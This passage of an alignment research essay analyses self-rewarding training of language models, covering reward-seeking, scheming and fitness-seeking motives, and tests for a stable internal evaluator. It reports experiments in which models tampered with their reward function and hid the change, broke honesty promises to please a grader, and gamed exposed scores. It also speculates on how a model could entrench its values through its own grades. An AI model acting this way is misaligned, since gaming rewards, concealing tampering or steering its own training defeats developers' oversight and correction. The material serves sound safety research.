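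Turner also predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. To refute this, a trained system would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks where the choice was clear, and try to influence the reward signal. It would have to do both without being told to maximise reward or trained on examples of reward maximisation. Refuting a stricter version of the prediction would also require evidence that the behaviour came from reinforcement learning and not from stories about misbehaving AI.

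### When the model holds the button

Turner advised keeping the reward button away from an agent until it could understand what pressing the button would do, because an agent might press it by accident early in training and get into the habit. Self-reward removes this precaution, since the model can reward itself from the first step of training.

Turner's account makes different predictions depending on what training reinforces. In Africa and Ting's experiment, the model got reward by awarding a high grade, so the account predicts that it will get into the habit of awarding high grades, whether or not it wants reward. Yuan and colleagues' method reinforces only answers, so the account predicts that the model will produce more answers like those graded highest.

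Self-reward also makes it harder to tell a model that values reward from one that values its own standard. With an outside judge, the two behave differently where the judge and the model disagree. If the judge prefers long summaries and the model thinks short ones are better, a model that values reward will write long ones. When the model judges itself, its own standard determines the reward, so both motives lead to the same summary. If the model gives its own poor summary a ten, the score is ambiguous too, because the model might value high scores or might think the summary is good.

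To tell the motives apart, researchers would have to separate the score from the judgement it records. They could do this by telling the summariser that the system will record a ten whatever it writes. A model that valued only the score would then have no reason to take care. But a model that kept writing well might be following a standard or acting out of habit, so the test can identify only a model that values the score alone.

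Offering to replace the model's judge with a lenient one would be more informative. A model that values high grades should accept, while one that values its present standard should refuse, like the planning agents that protect their current judge. A model with only habits has no particular reason to do either. The offer would need real consequences, because otherwise the model's answer might only repeat what it has read about AIs. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes "honest tests" of this kind, in which developers give an AI actual control over its weights and training inside a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. However, the AI may not believe the offer, and training against the results could teach it to distrust such offers.

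In a footnote to Turner's essay, Pope suggested that an AI might also seek control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it would not endorse. Pope called this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. A self-rewarding model would not have to seize control, because its developers have already given it some influence over what training reinforces.

### Which motivations gain influence

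The behavioural selection model is a way of predicting which motives training will favour. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) adopts this concept as a general language for describing AI models. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. To apply the model, one works out what a pattern would make the AI do, then follows the consequences along a causal diagram to see whether they increase the pattern's later influence.

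In this model, a motivation is a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about some result. This definition is close to reductionism because it describes how inputs lead to outputs and does not require a part of the network that corresponds to a motive.

Different motivations can do equally well under selection. Redwood Research calls an AI a fitness-seeker if it wants reward, or something else that leads directly to being selected. A schemer wants something that being selected makes possible, such as long-term power, and pursues reward as a means. A model with a patchwork of narrow motives, each suited to certain tasks, can also earn full reward. Since all of these models behave alike during training, which motivations form depends on other factors, such as which patterns the model already had and which are simplest to learn.

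For self-reward, the answer depends on whether the update covers the grade. The table below applies the model to both cases. Its entries are deductions, not experimental findings.

| Motivation | Training reinforces answers and grades | Training reinforces only answers |
|---|---|---|
| Do good work and grade it honestly | Loses ground to motives that award higher grades | Gains if its answers get better grades than others |
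| Get high grades | Gains by awarding top grades | Gains by writing what the judge favours |
| Grade generously | Gains directly | Gains nothing directly |
| Preserve a particular value | Gains by giving top grades to answers that express it | Gains if the judge favours answers that express it |

A model that seeks reward will not necessarily inflate the grades it gives itself. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so a model that receives a separate reward for checking its own work does the checking in a separate episode. In Africa and Ting's experiment, the answer and the grade shared a reward, so a reward-seeker would inflate the grade. Under Yuan and colleagues' method, the model receives no reward for grading, so a model that cared only about reward in the current episode would be indifferent to the grades it gave. If a meta-judge rewarded the grading,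 the same model would grade in whatever way the meta-judge rewarded.

An influence-seeker would behave differently. Redwood Research uses this term for a pattern that seeks to keep influencing the model's behaviour, even if that means less reward now. Such a pattern would have a stake in which answers its grades reinforced, because those answers would shape the later model. It is unknown whether self-reward training has ever produced one.

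### Whether a model could entrench its values

Self-reward can strengthen a model's existing preferences without any intent on the model's part. Suppose a model writes brief summaries 30% of the time and, when grading its own work, gives brief summaries 8 and long ones 6. The average grade is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.6, so a brief summary scores 1.4 above average and a long one 0.6 below, and training makes brief summaries more common. If the model graded long summaries higher, training would make brief ones rarer, even if the model had usually written brief ones before.

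Self-reward reinforces the preferences a model shows when it judges, which may differ from those it shows when it writes. For example, if a summariser avoids insults when writing but does not penalise them when grading, its grades will not reinforce its politeness.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* gives an exact way to calculate such changes in a small artificial model. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Let s be how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω (omega) be the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability. If every answer's trait score stays fixed, the change in the average trait is

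Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two. Suppose 40% of summaries sound assured, and an update makes each of these 1.15 times as likely and every other summary 0.9 times as likely. The assured share rises to 0.4 × 1.15 = 46%, and the covariance is 0.06.

The trait can spread without causing the reward, if it happens to go with answers that training favours. The study kept the rewards the same across several settings and changed only which answers carried the trait. The model's reward followed the same course in every setting, but the trait's course varied. A rising self-grade is therefore compatible with many different changes in the model's character.

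A judge's standards complicate the calculation because they can change during training. If s is the grade the model would give an answer, the full Price equation has another term:

change in average grade = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs],

where Δs is the change in the grade for the same answer, and the average is over the old answers. The covariance is what the crossed judge test measures when the old judge grades the new answers. The added term is the difference between the new judge's grades and the old judge's grades for those new answers. A value becomes entrenched only if the judge keeps favouring it, so that the added term doesn't undo the effect of the covariance.

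A model could in principle do this on purpose by giving high grades to answers that reflect its values and low grades to the rest. It could also give every answer the same grade, which would leave training nothing to reinforce. This is speculation. The model would have to know how the system used its grades, care about its later values, and apply the same plan in thousands of separate conversations. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Africa and Ting tested for this.

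A small experiment suggests that self-reward may preserve a model's character poorly. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria to follow. Training rewarded the rating only for being a valid number, so the model gained nothing directly by rating itself highly. In half of the 60 runs, Zhong told the model in the prompt that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself.

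All the runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the trained models behaved differently. The untrained model always said it was Qwen, made by Alibaba. Some trained versions claimed to be other systems, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Others declared love for the universe or wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. One learned to say that its answer deserved full marks, like the policy in Liu and colleagues' experiment that praised its own refusal.

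If the starting model had held firm values and its verdicts had protected them, the runs should have diverged less. It seems more likely that chance differences early in each run grew because the model rewarded them. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses the phrase "rich-get-richer" for dynamics in which an early advantage compounds. Zhong presents the work as a toy project, and a larger model with explicit criteria might be far steadier. Many of the trained models also said "yes" to almost any question, so their claims to have feelings are weak evidence of what they value.

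### What experiments show about motives

Most experiments on whether models pursue reward use an outside judge. They show what language models can learn to do about a reward, but apply to self-reward only by analogy.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether training a model on tasks where it could cheat in minor ways could lead it to tamper with its reward. The tasks ranged from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Researchers then put the model in a setting it had never been trained in, where it had access to a copy of its own training code, including the function that set its reward. It altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also tried to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt to alter its reward in 100,000 trials.

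The comparison suggests that the earlier cheating caused the tampering. Training the model not to flatter people made tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it. The researchers told the model it was in training and gave it a private space to plan, both of which favoured tampering. Tampering was still rare, which fits Turner's expectation that models seldom go after the reward signal itself. A self-rewarding model changes its reward by doing the grading its developers asked for, without having to break into anything as Anthropic's model did.

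Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) later looked for subtler signs of reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one thing and users or developers prefer the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy follows its grader's preference, the model is siding with the grader over users or developers.

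The two parties' preferences had to conflict, because when the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. A model that followed the grader might then have been trying to please the user. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and respond with whatever it thought the testers wanted.

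The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
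| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also followed the grader's preferences more than the earlier ones did on trivial matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their responses to conflicts between parties other than the grader changed much less. Training another model specifically to cheat at tests also made it more responsive to the grader, raising the average shift from 33 to 86 percentage points.

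Habits alone don't easily explain these results, because the two copies differed only in the documents they had read. But the results don't show why the late model sided with the grader. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning objected to calling the model a simple reward-seeker and concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

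The results don't refute Turner's prediction either. The o3 model that broke its promise did so to complete the task, so it was not giving up the task for reward, and it did not tamper with the reward signal. In an example that comes closer to refuting the prediction, a user asked for an odd number, but the model ignored the user after seeing data suggesting that the grader rewarded even ones. However, Højmark and colleagues selected that case as an illustration, and it still involves no tampering.

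Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why a trait like this spreads. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that breaks the change in how often a trait appears into the separate training pressures behind it. Højmark and colleagues suggest one such pressure. They expect continued training to make models rely more on following the grader's preferences, because doing so scores well in many environments. Measuring the pressures could test both that expectation and the old objection to Turner about mazes and sonnets.

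If one network judges every task in self-reward training, "write what I would grade highly" is a strategy that works on all of them. Training on varied tasks might therefore favour it over separate habits for essays, advice and summaries. To follow this strategy, a model would need some representation of its own verdict, which would be a step towards an internal evaluator. But simply sounding assured might work almost as well on all three tasks, and it requires no such representation.

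### Four tests for a stable evaluator

Goal realists and reductionists could both accept an evaluator as a goal if it behaved like one under pressure. The table lists four tests that a researcher could run on a self-rewarded model and on the same model before training.

| Test | Result that favours an evaluator | Result that favours a disposition |
|---|---|---|
| The standard holds across contexts | The model applies it to new tasks and formats, including ones where nobody gives a grade | It appears only in settings like those in training, or changes with the wording of the prompt |
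| Judging and generating agree | The model tends to write what it would rate highly, even when that goes against its usual style | Agreement is near chance, or depends on a surface feature such as length |
| Altering the evaluator alters generation | Changing the model's internal estimate of quality changes what it writes in the expected direction | Only the grade changes, or the writing breaks down generally |
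| The standard survives further training | It persists after unrelated training and still guides writing | It fades, or changes to match whatever the model now writes |

When a model is tested across contexts, a broad habit can look like a standard. Zhong found the trained models largely consistent across questions, although their personas seem to have come from accidents of training. Researchers should therefore choose cases where the habit and the standard conflict. For example, if a summariser usually sounds assured, they could give it an article whose findings are doubtful. The summary should become more hesitant if the model has an evaluator for accuracy, but not if it only has a habit of sounding assured. The cases should also cover different kinds of work, because Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may think about graders on coding tasks and ignore them in ordinary conversation.

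Tests of whether a model's judging and generating agree need careful controls, because a shared bias can produce agreement. Suppose the model's written verdicts favour the longer of two answers 80% of the time, its probabilities do the same, and the two are otherwise unrelated. They will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs without any shared standard of quality. Comparing answers of equal length would remove this effect. Zhou and colleagues' self-rewarded models did badly even without this correction, since their verdicts and probabilities agreed only about half the time. Zhou and colleagues later trained the two to agree, which makes the test less informative because separate mechanisms can learn to give matching results.

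Altering the evaluator gives the most direct evidence because it tests for causation, not just correlation. Besides raising the estimate of success partway through a flawed answer, researchers could lower it partway through a sound one, which should make the model revise more. Højmark and colleagues describe a precedent from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which steering the model against its internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. That grader was external, whereas a self-rewarded model might have one representation for "this is good" and another for "I would give this a ten". Altering each separately could show which one guides the writing, which would help distinguish valuing a standard from valuing a grade.

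The survival of a behavior through further training is, on its own, weak evidence that the model has a standard of quality. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models learned shortcuts such as claiming that their answers were correct, copying text to score well on automatic measures and manipulating an exposed score. Some of these shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove, although a model can learn all of them without a standard of quality. A persistent disposition can therefore outlast an evaluator that later training erodes.

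Retraining only the model's judging would be a more informative test. Researchers could take a self-rewarded summariser that prefers long summaries and train it on grading examples in which short ones win, with no reward or examples for its own writing. If an evaluator drives the writing, the summaries should become shorter too. If the model instead has a disposition to write at length, it should grade short summaries higher but keep writing long ones. The test should use a preference like length, where the model can already produce either kind of output. Training a model to check mathematics can improve its solutions by teaching it more mathematics, which would look the same as an evaluator taking effect.
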